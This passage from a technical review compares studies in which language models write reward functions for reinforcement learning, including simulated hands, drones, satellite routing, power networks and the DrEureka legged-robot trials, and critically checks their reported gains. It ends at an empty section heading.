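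A language model can choose sensible terms and still give them poor weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, looked at cases where Eureka's score fell from one round to the next. In 75% of them, the model had changed only the numbers. For a simulated hand turning an object, Eureka's reward was

$$e^{-kd}\,\big(1 + \tanh(c\,\omega)\big)$$

where $d$ is the error in the object's orientation and $\omega$ is its rotation speed. Over three rounds the model changed $k$ and $c$ from 5 and 0.5 to 10 and 1, then to 10 and 2. The scores were 1.05, 0.90 and 1.02, and the next round scored 0.96.

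A numerical optimiser can tune such numbers without calling the language model. As a simplified example, suppose a drone patrols for 60 seconds and can fly at up to 10 metres per second. Each second at speed $v$ uses $v^2$ joules. The task metric is the distance covered, but a flight that uses more than 4,000 joules scores zero because the drone needs the rest of its battery to get home. The language model writes

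$$r = w_1 v - w_2 v^2$$

with both weights set to 1. The terms are sensible, but at ordinary speeds the energy penalty is far too large. Each second's choice is independent of the others, so the best speed is $w_1/(2w_2)$, up to the limit of 10. The optimiser keeps $w_1$ at 1 and changes $w_2$, and each row below costs one training run.

| $w_2$ | Learned speed (m/s) | Energy used (J) | Distance (m) | Task metric |
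|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 3,840 | 480 | 480 |

The task metric rises from 30 to 480 without any change to the code. If the model had left out the energy term, the drone would always fly at full speed and score zero for any positive value of $w_1$. A search therefore also needs a way to change the reward's terms.

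Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose the next weights when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts a score for each untried set of weights and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the weights $\theta$ with the highest expected improvement,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ f(\theta) - y^*)\big]$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the unknown score and $y^*$ is the best score so far. Weights can rank highly because the model predicts a good score or because the score is very uncertain.

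### Uncertainty as a filter

Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, combines this optimiser with a filter. DeepSeek-V3 writes 16 rewards, and the program compares their terms by wording and meaning. Each term's uncertainty score is 1 minus the share of rewards that contain a near-identical term, so a term found in 12 of the 16 rewards would score 0.25. When several whole rewards are nearly identical, the program keeps one at random and discards the others before training.

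Removing duplicate rewards saves training runs even if agreement between rewards is a poor guide to quality. Treating agreement as a sign of reliability is riskier, because a model can make the same mistake in all 16 rewards, just as it can repeat a wrong ranking in Lin's method.

The optimiser also uses the uncertainty scores in its search, staying closer to the best weight found so far when a term is uncertain. Yang and colleagues say that uncertain rewards also get extra tuning steps, in case they contain a useful new idea. But their published pseudocode divides the number of steps by the uncertainty, which would give those rewards fewer steps.

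URDP and Eureka were compared on 35 tasks, using the same language model and learning algorithm settings. The first pair of result columns gives the average number of training runs each method needed to reach its best reward. The second pair gives their scores when both had the same number of runs.

| Benchmark | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac (9 tasks) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
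| Two-handed (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 47% | 68% |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 45% | 79% |

Yang and colleagues report that URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. That figure weights each benchmark equally, and weighting each task equally raises it to about 61%. They also report a 132% improvement in the Isaac score, but the improvement calculated from their scores is 113%.

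They also tested the parts separately on six tasks. Without the filter, reaching similar quality took more training runs. When the language model tuned the weights itself, scores were lower than when the optimiser did so with the same number of runs. This is the most direct support for leaving the weights to an optimiser, since both versions still separated the reward terms from their weights.

New terms can matter more than tuning, though. On the hand task, URDP replaced a distance term with a velocity term, which raised the score from 0.93 to 1.58 before any tuning. The full search reached about 1.88, so more than two-thirds of the gain came from the new term.

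*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes CoUR, a closely related system. CoUR also compares terms by wording and meaning, but it has the language model rewrite the most uncertain ones. It then tunes each term separately against its own objective, such as speed or stability, before combining them. This makes each search smaller but could miss interactions between terms. In the drone example, tuning for speed alone would not account for energy use.

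CoUR scored 5.62 on the Isaac tasks and 65.6% on the two-handed tasks, compared with 2.66 and 55.3% for Eureka. Its Isaac score is 111% higher, but separating the reward terms improved results by an average of only 12.4% over tuning the reward as a whole. The uncertainty analysis reduced training iterations by 20%. Mo doesn't name the language model or give the total number of training runs, so it is hard to tell where the rest of the gain came from.

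### Rewards for progress through subtasks

The Progress Reward Model avoids a search altogether. In a single reply, GPT-4o divides a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It also writes code that identifies the current step and measures how much of it the robot has completed. Progress $\Phi$ is the number of completed steps plus the completed fraction of the current one. A fixed formula then gives the reward:

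$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \text{bonus for success}$$

This is potential-based shaping, with the language model writing only the potential. The policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current step's description.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tests the method on 15 manipulation tasks with five seeds. On nearly all the tasks, the method learned faster and reached higher success rates than Text2Reward, the expert rewards and ELLM, which rewards an agent for following a language model's plan. It succeeded almost every time at lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the other methods stayed below 15%. These results concern the speed of policy learning. The paper doesn't include Eureka as a baseline, so the results don't show whether a search would have found equally good rewards.

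The shaping formula made a large difference. When agents received $\Phi$ directly as their reward at every step, success rose at first and then fell, even as the total reward kept rising. This was probably because an agent could keep collecting reward by staying close to completion without finishing.

The formula can also limit the harm from bad code. In a published example for picking up and placing an object, the program measures the approach by comparing the gripper's current distance to the object with its distance to where the object started. These distances are equal until the object moves, so approaching the object earns no progress within that step. Progress later rises towards 3 but drops to 1 when the object reaches its goal. A drop from 2.9 to 1 reduces the agent's reward by about 1.9, not counting the success bonus. In a potential, such errors are more likely to slow learning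 than to change which policy is best.

### Rewards chosen by their test scores

The same kind of search can find rewards for training a language model to reason. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used Kimi K2 to write rewards for training Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The learning algorithm was GRPO, which resembles PPO but scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Each candidate reward was added to three fixed rewards for format and correctness.

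Kimi K2 wrote ten rewards in each of five rounds. After 500 training steps with each reward, the program scored the trained model on all 1,319 test questions and put the ranked scores into the next prompt. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics processor.

Ahmadi and colleagues rank by F1, which they describe as a balance between correctness and readable formatting. By their definitions, each question counts as right, wrong or unreadable, so F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is accuracy. Ranking by F1 therefore gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. The fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609 and an accuracy of 43.8%. The best combination added five generated rewards and reached an F1 of 0.795 and an accuracy of 66.0%.

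Using the test questions to choose the rewards makes this gain look larger than it would be on new questions. Some candidates score well partly because their training run happened to go well or because these particular questions suit them, and such candidates tend to rank higher. Even if all 50 were equally good, the top-ranked one would look better than the rest.

 

Judging roughly from the number of questions and the spread between seeds, luck alone could raise the score of the best of 50 equally good candidates by up to about 5 percentage points. The reported gain is much larger, at 22 points, so the improvement is probably real but overstated. Two retraining runs with new seeds averaged 64.0%, a figure less affected by luck in training. But these runs used the same test questions, so they can't show how well the rewards work on other questions. A cleaner design would rank candidates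 on questions held back from the 7,473 in the training set and use the test set once, at the end.

Most of the gain came from picking the best candidates, a step that used the test set, rather than from improvement between rounds. The average candidate's F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round, slightly below that of the fixed rewards alone, to 0.632 in the last.

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the gain comes from ranked feedback, since five rewards drawn at random gave an F1 of only 0.047. But that single draw included a reward for short reasoning that had scored 0.059 by itself, which probably explains the low score. Formatting may also explain part of the gain. When the program accepted answers in any format, the score for a combination with three generated rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, matching the larger combinations. The published comparison does not include this correction for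 the fixed rewards alone.

### How far the results can be compared

These methods can't be ranked by their gains over Eureka, because Eureka's score varies so much. Its average on the Isaac tasks is 0.63 with GPT-4o mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o in *RF-Agent*, 1.61 in Yang and colleagues' tests, and 2.66 in Mo's. *RF-Agent* covers only seven of the nine tasks, and the language models also differ. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's score by 1.37, more than tree search added with either model. The cabinet task may also distort the other Isaac averages.

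The number of training runs differs just as widely, from one or two for CARD to 512 for RF-Agent on the two-handed tasks. The fairest comparisons are within a single study that gives each method the same language model and number of training runs, as *RF-Agent*, Heng and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues do. The robot studies that name their language models used ones from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models may benefit less from an elaborate search.

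| Method | Feedback used in the search | Candidate training runs | Result against Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD | Training statistics, recorded episodes and preference test | 1 or 2 before the final run | Similar or better learning curves on 12 tasks |
| RF-Agent | Scores and statistics from the whole tree | 80 (Isaac), 512 (two-handed) | Isaac: 1.70 against 0.63, or 2.68 against 2.00 |
| Reward observation space evolution | Record of variables, plus the best reward's results | Up to 80 | Better on 9 tasks, level on 5, worse on 6 |
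| URDP | Agreement between rewards, training statistics and scores for each set of weights | 32 to 58 on average to reach its best reward | Isaac: 3.42 against 1.61; two-handed: 68% against 47%; ManiSkill2: 79% against 45% |
| CoUR | Similarity between terms and scores for each set of weights | Not stated | Isaac: 5.62 against 2.66; two-handed: 65.6% against 55.3% |
| Progress Reward Model | None | None before the final run | Not compared |
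| Search for reasoning rewards | Ranked test scores | 50, plus 7 combinations | Not compared |

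## Simulation case studies in drone and satellite networks

Papers on wireless networks make some of the most direct claims that generated rewards speed up convergence and stabilise policies. Li and colleagues' drone study is one example, and other researchers have run similar experiments with energy-saving drones, groups of drones and satellites. All of these researchers train and test their policies in simulators, and most compare the generated reward with just one hand-written reward.

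### One drone and four users

Li and colleagues place the four users in a square with 1-kilometre sides and start the drone at one corner. In each one-second slot the drone can fly up to 100 metres horizontally, and an episode lasts 50 slots. GPT-4o writes and revises the reward for the flight path, and PPO trains the policy.

The most useful baseline is a policy trained with the same algorithm on a hand-written reward for reducing the backlog of the bottleneck user, the one with the most data left to send. Two simpler baselines are a random policy and a drone that flies towards the geometric centre of the users.

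The reward that GPT-4o produced has three terms:

$$r_t = -\text{VaR}_q(d_t) + \mu \sum_n \min(d_{n,t},\, u_{n,t}) + \kappa\, \Delta_t$$

Here $d_{n,t}$ is the amount of data user $n$ still has to send, and $u_{n,t}$ is the amount the user's radio link could carry in this slot. $\Delta_t$ is how many metres closer the drone gets to the bottleneck user.

The first term penalises the tail of the backlog distribution. $\text{VaR}_q$ (value at risk) is the smallest amount such that at least a share $q$ of users have no more than that left to send. The second term rewards data actually sent, so a fast link to a user who has already finished adds no reward. The third rewards the drone for approaching the bottleneck user and penalises it for retreating.

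In an invented time step, the four users might stand as follows, in megabits:

| User | Data left | Link capacity in this slot | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 2 |

With $q = 0.9$, the first term is −40, because only user A's backlog is large enough to cover 90% of four users. The users send 17 megabits in total, which adds 8.5 at $\mu = 0.5$. If the drone flies 60 metres closer to user A and $\kappa$ is 0.05 per metre, the third term adds 3:

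$$r_t = -40 + 8.5 + 3 = -28.5$$

If the drone flies 60 metres away from user A instead, the reward is −34.5. The first two terms are the same in both cases because they depend on where the drone already is, so only the third term changes immediately with the drone's choice.

A reward equal to minus the largest backlog would be −40 for both moves. The benefit of the better move would appear in the reward two slots later, after the stronger link had carried more data. With Li and colleagues' radio settings and a starting distance of 800 metres, user A's backlog would then differ by only about 0.4 megabits between the two moves. The difference persists in later slots, so an agent can learn from it, but the signal is delayed and small compared with a penalty of 40. This makes it plausible that the third term speeds up learning.

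The generated reward may also be closer to the hand-written one than it looks. With four users, $\text{VaR}_q$ is the largest backlog whenever $q$ is above 0.75. The first term then penalises the same quantity as the hand-written reward, and GPT-4o adds only the other two terms. At $q = 0.75$, the first term in the example would be −30 and would exclude user A, although the task is to minimise the longest delay. Li and colleagues give ranges for $q$ and the two weights but not the values they used.

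In any episode where all the users finish, the second term adds up to $\mu$ times the total amount of data, whichever route the drone takes. It therefore rewards fast and slow routes equally, apart from the effect of discounting, which favours sending data early.

The third term resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and its target changes whenever a different user becomes the bottleneck. If users A and B have similar backlogs, a drone could fly towards A until B has more left to send, then turn towards B, and collect reward in both directions. The backlog penalty discourages delay, so this may never increase the total reward in practice, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

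### The evidence on latency, convergence and stability

Li and colleagues report that the policy trained on the generated reward had 13.7% lower latency than the one trained on the hand-written reward, about 25% lower than the drone that headed for the centre, and about 45% lower than the random policy.

Two other layouts each had two low-demand users and two high-demand users, who sent twice as many queries and required more accurate answers. The high-demand users were far from the drone's starting point in one layout and close to it in the other. In both, latency was 11.7% lower with the generated reward than with the hand-written one. In the first layout, the centre-seeking drone cut latency by 27.4% compared with the random policy, and PPO with the hand-written reward cut it by a further 10.8%. Changing the reward therefore reduced latency about as much as replacing a fixed flight rule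 with a trained policy.

The evidence on convergence is weaker. Li and colleagues say that the generated reward made training converge faster and more stably, but they base this on a plot of the mean and variance of latency during training. They don't report how many episodes either policy needed to reach a given latency. The policy trained with the generated reward had lower latency throughout training, which could reflect either faster learning or a better final policy.

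They don't say how many seeds the plot covers either, so the shading could show variation between runs or between episodes of one run. Their other evidence for stability is a map of the flight paths, on which the drone trained with the generated reward takes a smoother route with fewer detours. The map concerns smoothness of behaviour, which they don't measure. The reduction in latency is the only claim about this drone that they quantify.

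GPT-4o also had more than one attempt. In the sample prompt, the best candidate's final latency is 18% below the worst's, a larger gap than the 13.7% between the generated and hand-written rewards. If candidates vary this much, picking the best of several could account for a good part of the gain, and a person who wrote several rewards and kept the best would benefit in the same way.

### A position term for saving energy

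A few months earlier, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking*, had used GPT-4o to reduce a drone's energy use. The drone serves ten terminals (sensors and other small devices) scattered over a 300 m × 300 m area. It powers the terminals by radio, collects their data and relays it to a base station. The task metric is the total energy that the drone and terminals use.

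The hand-written reward, which came from earlier research on drones, and the generated one differ by a single term:

$$\text{hand-written: } w \cdot \text{energy} \cdot \text{penalty}$$
$$\text{generated: } (w_1 \cdot \text{energy} + w_2 \cdot \text{position}) \cdot \text{penalty}$$

The position term encourages the drone to stay near the centre of the terminals, where flights are shorter and data transfers faster. Cai and colleagues trained policies with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and with TD3, a later version that guards against overestimating how good an action is. With TD3, the generated reward lowered final energy use by up to 7.2%. When they varied packet size, the largest saving was 6.2%, for the smallest packets.

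They asked for several reward functions but checked only that the reply succeeded, its format was valid and the function returned the right type of value. They did not train policies on several candidates to select the reward, as Li and colleagues did. The gain therefore can't come from repeated selection, but it can come from the extra term.

If the hand-written reward measures energy correctly, its best policy already uses the least energy possible within the constraints, apart from the effect of discounting. Adding a position term can't lower that minimum; it can only help an agent get closer to it within the 200 training episodes. The 7.2% energy saving therefore probably comes from better learning, and the hand-written reward might have matched it with longer training or better settings.

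Whether the term helps also depends on where the terminals are. If five terminals were at each end of the square, the centre would be far from all of them, and the reward would draw the drone away from them. Cai and colleagues placed the terminals at random, which suits a term that favours the centre.

*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of up to 6.8% with TD3. This result adds little independent support because several of the same researchers used the same two formulas on a very similar task.

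The tutorial does use a different method to choose between candidates. The language model invents sample states, actions and rewards, and the program uses them to estimate each function's Lipschitz constant,

$$L = \sup_{s_1 \neq s_2} \frac{|R(s_1) - R(s_2)|}{\lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert}$$

which is the steepest rate at which the reward changes from one state to another. The program picks the function with the lowest value, on the grounds that smoother rewards make training faster and more stable. This costs no training runs, but scaling a reward down is enough to lower $L$, and a constant reward would score a perfect zero. The candidates first have to pass a check that they fit the task, which should exclude such extreme cases, but the ranking can still favour a weak signal over a useful one. The tutorial describes the resulting energy use as more stable, again on the basis of a training plot.

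### Four drones that have to cooperate

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications*, report a much larger gain. In their simulation, four drones jointly transmit data to ten users on the ground. The task metric is spectral efficiency, the users' data rate per hertz of radio spectrum. The drones have realistic flight dynamics, so they can miss the positions their policies output.

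Each drone learns its own policy with MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents. If all four receive the same reward for the team's data rate, it is hard to isolate the effect of each drone's actions. A good reward therefore needs terms for both the whole team and each drone.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 in their system, LERE, which writes three candidate rewards per round and uses a test similar to CARD's to reject some before training. They compared LERE with Eureka and with a hand-written reward made up of spectral efficiency, a collision penalty and a penalty for missing the target position. They added the last term to make the comparison fairer. Spectral efficiency reached 3.08 bits per second per hertz with the hand-written reward, 3.73 with Eureka's and 6.58 with LERE's.

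The results from each round help to explain the gain. On the position-error measure, lower is better.

| Reward | Main terms or changes | Spectral efficiency | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Efficiency, collisions, position error | 3.08 | 0.36 |
| LERE, first draft | Efficiency, collisions, position error, boundary | 2.74 | 0.26 |
| LERE, first revision | Adds interference and each drone's share of the data rate | 4.32 | 0.07 |
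| LERE, second revision | Reduces a drone's share when it misses its target | 6.58 | 0.04 |
| LERE, third revision | Changes only the weights | 6.29 | 0.04 |

LERE's first draft of the reward had almost the same terms as the hand-written reward and reached a slightly lower spectral efficiency. LERE surpassed the hand-written reward only after it added credit for each drone's contribution, which the hand-written reward lacks. Efficiency fell to 1.79 with only the team terms of the best reward and was 4.35 with only the individual terms. The gain seems to come from combining the two kinds of terms, along with the feedback that led the model to do so. Without feedback that compared rewards with the drones' states at individual steps, the search reached only 3.92.

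Rewarding agents for their individual contributions is an established idea in multi-agent learning, and a person might have added such a reward if they had revised the hand-written one three times. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 could add it automatically with 12 queries, compared with 96 for Eureka, but not what a person would have achieved with the same feedback.

Wang, Mu and colleagues also infer faster convergence from training curves, and their tables report single values with no spread across seeds. The third revision changed only the weights, yet it made training fluctuate more.

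Their experiments raise a further doubt about the single-drone results. Policies trained on the assumption that drones reach every target exactly lost 38% to 46% of their spectral efficiency when tested with realistic flight, depending on the reward. Li and colleagues did not model momentum, so their drone can reverse direction at full speed from one second to the next. The 11.7% advantage they report might grow or shrink on a drone with momentum.

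### Satellite routing against an expert's reward

*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) has the strongest baseline among these studies, a reward that domain experts had written for the same simulator. The simulation has 140 satellites in low Earth orbit, each of which chooses which neighbour to send a data packet to next. The experts' reward combines distance and queueing time with fixed bonuses and penalties for events such as deliveries and loops.

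GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each designed a reward in separate searches. The program trained agents on each candidate for 0.2 seconds of simulated time, or about 35,000 training steps. A search ended once agents trained on a candidate delivered more data per second than agents trained on the expert reward, which happened by the third round. The researchers then trained new agents on the chosen reward for one simulated second and tested them for 12 seconds without further learning. The results below are means and standard deviations over ten seeds. Path stretch is the number of hops a packet takes divided by the fewest possible.

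| Reward | Data delivered (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 ± 2.4 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 1.57 ± 0.09 |

The expert reward delivered the most data, about 3% more than Opus's reward and 10% more than GPT-5.4's. With ten runs each, the 42 Mbps gap between the expert's and Opus's rewards is smaller than its standard error of about 59 Mbps, so the two are effectively tied. The half-millisecond difference in delay is also well within the noise.

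The table directly shows how much results varied between seeds, and the generated rewards were not more stable overall than the expert's. The amount of data delivered varied almost twice as much with GPT-5.4's reward as with the expert's. With Opus's reward, it varied about as much as with the expert's, while delay varied slightly more and path stretch varied less.

GPT-5.4's reward also shows the risk of relying on short probe runs. It beat the expert reward in the 0.2-second search and delivered the most data at most checkpoints during the longer training, but the finished policy came last in the final test of routing data as the satellites moved.

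Opus's reward was more elaborate than the expert's. It ranked neighbouring satellites by data rate, and penalised every hop and any packet that bounced back and forth. These additions did not clearly improve the results, so more terms don't guarantee a better reward. Casas and colleagues claim only performance comparable to the baseline without manual reward engineering. That is still useful where no expert reward exists, though their search relied on the baseline's score as its stopping criterion.

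### The 89.4% claim for power networks

The most striking stability figure in this literature is second-hand. In their paper on the energy-saving drone, Cai and colleagues write that a language model's reward shaping reduced performance variance in power distribution networks by 89.4% compared with "conventional fixed-reward methods". Their source for the figure is Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RL2*.

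The figure does not appear in that paper, which also has no conventional fixed reward as a baseline. The researchers wrote the main reward as the negative of the operating cost and had the language model Qwen-max write penalties for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines. They compared the model's first, intermediate and final penalties, and also solved the problem with a mathematical optimiser to find the theoretical best result.

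The results cover two standard test networks, with 33 and 69 connection points, and five seeds. Each entry is a mean and standard deviation.

| Network | Penalties | Operating cost | Voltages outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points | First | 15.04 ± 0.48 | 8.50% ± 4.09 |
| 33 points | Final | 15.12 ± 0.30 | 0.14% ± 0.13 |
| 69 points | First | 25.73 ± 1.02 | 4.53% ± 0.03 |
| 69 points | Final | 30.38 ± 0.50 | 0.11% ± 0.07 |

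Revision clearly made the policies safer. The spread between seeds also fell in three of the four comparisons, but it more than doubled for voltage violations on the larger network. No pair of rows shows an 89.4% reduction in either the standard deviation or the variance.

Part of the fall in spread comes from the lower average, since violations that average 0.14% can't easily vary by four percentage points. As a percentage of the average, the spread on the smaller network roughly doubled, from about 50% to nearly 100%.

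On the larger network, the extra safety came with an 18% rise in operating costs. The optimiser found a solution there that cost 24.11 and had no violations. The study used a typical day both to judge each set of penalties during the search and to report the final results, so the results may look better than they would under other conditions. The study is good evidence that feedback helps a language model improve its own penalties, but it gives no evidence on whether those penalties make training more stable than a person's would. The 89.4% figure is best left out.

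### A comparison with equal terms and equal tuning

Across the four comparisons with a hand-written reward, the generated one usually had more terms, and it often had a search behind it.

| Researchers | Hand-written reward | Generated reward | Result with the generated reward | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Backlog of the bottleneck user | Tail backlog, data sent, approach | 11.7% to 13.7% lower latency | Not stated |
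| Cai and colleagues | Energy, penalty | Energy, position, penalty | Up to 7.2% less energy | Not stated |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues | Three terms | Six terms | 114% higher spectral efficiency | Not stated |
| Casas and colleagues | Expert's routing reward | More detailed routing reward | 3% or 9% less data delivered | 10 |

In such a comparison, the generated reward differs in its author, terms and weights, and its author may also have seen the results of earlier attempts. Lower latency therefore shows that the generated reward worked better overall, but not which of these differences was responsible.

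A fairer experiment would give a person as many training runs as the model had. Suppose GPT-4o tried 20 rewards for the drone, and the best led to a latency of 12 seconds, compared with 14 for the hand-written reward. An engineer could receive the three generated terms and 20 training runs to tune their weights. If the engineer also reached 12 seconds, the gain would be due to the terms and not to GPT-4o's choice of weights.

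That test would give the engineer the model's ideas, so it couldn't show whether a person would have thought of them. A second engineer should receive only what the model received: the task description, the environment's code and the results of each run. If this engineer also reached 12 seconds in 20 runs, the model would have saved labour but found nothing a person would have missed. If the engineer got stuck at 14 seconds, the case for using the model would be much stronger. The test would need several engineers, since one could be unusually good or bad, and every final reward would have to be evaluated on the same set of seeds.

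None of the four studies includes either test. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Yuanhang Li, 2026) comes closest, comparing ways of setting weights for the same five reward terms. A satellite divides its bandwidth between 19 beams, and the terms cover data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. With fixed weights, the satellite delivered 331 Mbps, averaged over three seeds. Hand-written rules that changed the weights with the traffic gave 343 Mbps, and a small neural network gave 358 Mbps. A fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-4B, gave 192 Mbps.

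This experiment keeps the terms the same, but it doesn't test offline reward design, because the language model kept changing the weights while PPO was training. Yuanhang Li attributes the poor result to oscillating weights, since PPO can't estimate future rewards reliably when their definition keeps changing. On unfamiliar traffic patterns, nearly constant weights gave 342 Mbps, compared with 103 Mbps for weights adjusted to each pattern. An offline designer avoids this problem by fixing the reward before the final training run. The language model, Qwen3-4B, is also far smaller than those in the other studies.

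The same experiments show why the tuning budget matters. On one unfamiliar traffic pattern, raising the weight on switching by 20% increased the data rate by 157 Mbps after a short training run. This was the largest effect in many such trials, so chance probably inflated it. Even so, if changing one weight can affect the results this much, a hand-written reward with untuned weights is a weak baseline.

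People may rarely have time to tune a reward 20 times, but nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had refined their rewards by trial and error, so the single untuned formula in the published comparisons does not represent normal practice either. For an engineer who wants to save time, a useful comparison would count hours of work as well as training runs, but the claim that a language model designs better rewards than a person needs the stricter test.

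## Tests on physical robots and on logged data

A bad candidate reward wastes only computing time in a simulator, but it can break a motor on a physical robot, and it could harm a patient in a hospital. Researchers who work with robots or patients have to choose a reward without testing each candidate on them. They rely on a simulator that only approximates the robot, or on records of decisions that other people made.

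### Why a reward that wins in simulation can fail on hardware

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to train policies in simulation and then run them on physical robots without further training. The main task was to make the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 metres per second. The task metric measured only how closely the robot kept to that speed. A simulated robot can score well on it by overworking its motors or moving in a way that real physics would not allow. Safety terms in the reward tend to slow the robot somewhat, so the search is more likely to select rewards without them.

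When the prompt contained no safety instructions, GPT-4 wrote a reward for speed, with penalties for abrupt changes in action and for body rotation. The simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second, but it dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground. The physical robot, running the same policy, fell face-first at the starting line.

Ma and colleagues then added safety instructions. The new prompt explained that the policy would run on a real robot and asked for a torso height of 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. GPT-4 responded with a product of five terms:

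$$r = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5g} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $g$ measures tilt and $\Delta$ is the change in action since the last step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is beyond its limits and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, running at the right speed can't make up for bad posture. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 39%, and one joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero.

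This reward led to a lower speed in simulation, 1.70 metres per second, but the physical robot ran at 1.21 metres per second. The ranking of the two rewards in simulation was therefore the reverse of their ranking on the real robot. GPT-4 usefully turned the safety requirements into a formula and balanced them, but a person supplied those requirements, so GPT-4 did not work out for itself what the real robot would need.

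### Choosing the ranges of simulated physics

A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and a real motor may be weaker. Domain randomization prepares a policy for such differences by varying the simulator's physical properties at random during training. The ranges of these properties should be wide enough to cover the real robot, but if they are too wide, the policy may fail to learn or may use too much force.

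DrEureka sets the ranges in two steps. A program first takes the policy trained on the safe reward and runs it in altered simulators, changing one property at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 then receives these limits and chooses which properties to vary, and by how much. One of its choices for the running task included these ranges:

| Property | Values searched | Limits given to GPT-4 | Range GPT-4 chose |
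|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4's explanation for the small changes in gravity was that they imitate slight slopes. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the measured limits, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Testing one property at a time could still miss bad combinations, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

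### What the quadruped and hand trials measured

Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with a reward and physics ranges that robotics researchers had designed for the same robot. They trained policies with three random seeds for each set of ranges and ran the policies on a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
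| Generated | No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Generated | Human-written | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Generated | Generated, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Generated | Generated, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

With human-written physics ranges, the generated and human-written rewards led to almost the same speed (1.35 and 1.32, respectively). Most of DrEureka's speed advantage therefore appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the ranges. The generated reward gave more consistent results across trials and seeds, but three seeds are too few to be sure of that.

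The same pair of rewards provides some evidence on convergence speed. In simulation, policies trained with the generated reward needed less interaction to learn and reached higher final performance. Policies trained with the human-written reward made little progress unless a curriculum gradually raised the target speed. But the human-designed policy had to learn a range of speeds, while DrEureka's had to learn only one. The faster learning also did not make the physical robot noticeably faster.

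The best of the 16 sets also had an advantage because Ma and colleagues chose it after testing policies from every set on the robot. They acknowledge that DrEureka has no way to pick the most promising policy beforehand, so an engineer would have to run many untested policies on the robot to get that result.

A second experiment used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand. It had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible, sensing only the angles of its own joints. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn, without dropping it. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, also without a drop. That is 2.9 times as much rotation, or 190% more, not the nearly 300% more that Ma and colleagues report. Across all 16 sets, the hand turned the cube 4.67 radians on average and held it for an average of 16.3 seconds. A typical DrEureka policy was therefore faster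 than the human-designed one but less reliable.

Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, loosely tethered to a person, and for more than four minutes outdoors at limited speed. The simulator had modeled the soft ball as rigid. The method can evidently produce a working reward for a new physical task, though there was no human-written reward to compare it with.

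### Later hardware trials

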